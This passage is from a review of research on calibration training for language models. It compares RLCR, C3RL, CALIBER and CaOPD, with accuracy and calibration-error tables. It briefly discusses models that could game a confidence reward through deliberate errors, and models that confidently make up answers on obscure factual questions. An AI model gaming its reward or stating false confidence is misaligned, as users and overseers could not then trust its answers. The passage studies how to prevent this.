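Trained with only the Brier term, Llama reached the lowest calibration error in the table but lost almost two thirds of its accuracy, as the objection predicts. Qwen's accuracy still rose, though less than with the other rewards, so training with only the Brier term doesn't always reduce accuracy.

RLCR's accuracy was 1.5 and 2.6 points below that of training for correctness alone. Yang and colleagues suspect that some deliberate errors remained. Another possible cause is that RLCR's reward formula gives a model little incentive to learn to answer questions it nearly always gets wrong. Raising the chance of a right answer from zero to 10% adds 0.10 to the expected reward in correctness-only training, but only 0.01 under RLCR.

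The C3RL method replaces the Brier score with a simpler bonus. The model states its confidence on a scale of 1 to 10. It earns the bonus if it is right with confidence above 5 or wrong with confidence of 5 or below, and otherwise loses the same amount. Another term rewards right answers to questions the model got wrong in all ten attempts before training, and penalizes wrong answers to questions it always got right before training.

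C3RL gave Llama its highest accuracy, but C3RL's bonus isn't a proper scoring rule. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns the same bonus whether it states a confidence of 6 or 10. That may be why C3RL calibrated Qwen better than RLCR did but calibrated Llama worse, leaving Llama's calibration error slightly higher than before training.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reasoning model should state its confidence both before and after working through a problem, because it can only estimate how often it solves similar problems until it has a particular answer to judge.

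CALIBER rewards each estimate for closeness to its own target, again using squared error. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds six times. The target for the first estimate is 75% in all eight attempts, while the target for the second is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two. A reward for correctness again keeps the model from benefiting from deliberate errors.

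The researchers trained two models on mathematics and also tested them on other subjects, including SimpleQA's short factual questions. The table shows accuracy and ECE, using the second estimate for CALIBER.

| Model and test | Before training | Correctness only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 76.1%, 0.208 | 78.9%, 0.211 | 78.6%, 0.092 | 78.0%, 0.028 |
| 30B, mathematics | 75.1%, 0.137 | 83.3%, 0.162 | 82.6%, 0.029 | 81.7%, 0.022 |
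| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.1%, 0.720 | 4.9%, 0.789 | 4.9%, 0.546 | 5.0%, 0.296 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 3.6%, 0.887 | 5.1%, 0.942 | 4.9%, 0.437 | 4.9%, 0.399 |

On mathematics, the two models trained with CALIBER were 0.9 and 1.6 points less accurate than those trained for correctness alone. CALIBER clearly improved on RLCR for the smaller model but barely did for the larger one. The researchers used the mathematics test to choose which saved version of each model to report, so those results may be slightly inflated for every method.

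SimpleQA is the harder test of whether the models learned to recognize what they don't know. CALIBER greatly reduced their overconfidence, but judging by the remaining errors, the smaller model's confidence still averaged about 35% and the larger model's about 45%, when only 5% of their answers were right. Models are likely to make up precise answers to questions about obscure facts, and training on mathematics only partly prepared these models for such questions.

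To check whether the two targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. The swap raised calibration error for both models on the three subjects outside mathematics. On mathematics, it raised the larger model's error but slightly lowered the smaller model's.

### Separating confidence from a teacher's answer

A model that learns from a teacher that has seen the solution can copy the teacher's near-certainty without having the evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues propose CaOPD, which keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces the teacher's confidence.

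CaOPD first has the student attempt a question several times without help, and a program checks the answers. If three of eight are right, the student's success rate is 37.5%. CaOPD replaces the confidence stated at the end of the student's response with this figure, and does the same in the material the teacher sees. Training then continues as usual. The student still learns its reasoning from the better-informed teacher, but is trained to state a confidence that matches how often it succeeds alone.

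The table compares CaOPD with RLCR and with ordinary distillation, in which the teacher sees one of the model's own successful attempts. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE.

| Model and task | Ordinary distillation | CaOPD | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 80.6%, 0.157 | 80.3%, 0.141 | 65.8%, 0.143 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 66.2%, 0.298 | 70.9%, 0.133 | 61.9%, 0.175 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science | 63.0%, 0.286 | 64.0%, 0.241 | 53.4%, 0.229 |
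| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 68.0%, 0.314 | 67.6%, 0.180 | 60.6%, 0.214 |

CaOPD improved calibration in all four cases with almost no loss of accuracy. RLCR's calibration was similar on science, but its accuracy was 4 to 9 points below that of GRPO, the comparable method that rewards only correctness. Damani and colleagues had found a loss of less than one point. They started from a base model and Zhang and colleagues from finished chatbots, which may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, so their results for RLCR deserve some caution. But Finlay and colleagues, who found only a small loss on mathematics, found a large one on graduate-level science questions, where their 30B model got 43% right when trained with RLCR and 60% when rewarded only for correctness. RLCR's effect on accuracy evidently depends on the model and the task.

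CaOPD can also overcorrect. When the teacher worked from expert demonstrations, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on science fell from 97% to 38%, although half its answers were right. After training on tool use, its calibration error on chemistry was 0.36 with CaOPD and 0.60 with ordinary distillation, so CaOPD too only partly corrected calibration on an unfamiliar task.

A further limit is that the method trains the model to state the same confidence after a good attempt at a question as after a bad one. Finlay and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models with one confidence target per question. These models were worse calibrated than CALIBER's on mathematics, but slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones in five of six tests on other subjects. This limit may therefore matter less than it seems.

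### Costs and use in practice

RLCR, CALIBER and CaOPD don't change how specific an answer is, so they don't make it less informative. Their extra computation is mostly in training. CaOPD works best with about eight attempts per question during training, which some forms of distillation generate anyway, and the trained model needs only one attempt to answer. In these experiments, all three methods also relied on checking answers automatically, which is easy for mathematics but much harder for an essay or medical advice.

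None of these experiments trained a leading commercial model. The largest models had about 30 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Claude Opus 4.6 was well calibrated on chemistry questions, but Anthropic hasn't published enough to show whether a similar reward was responsible.
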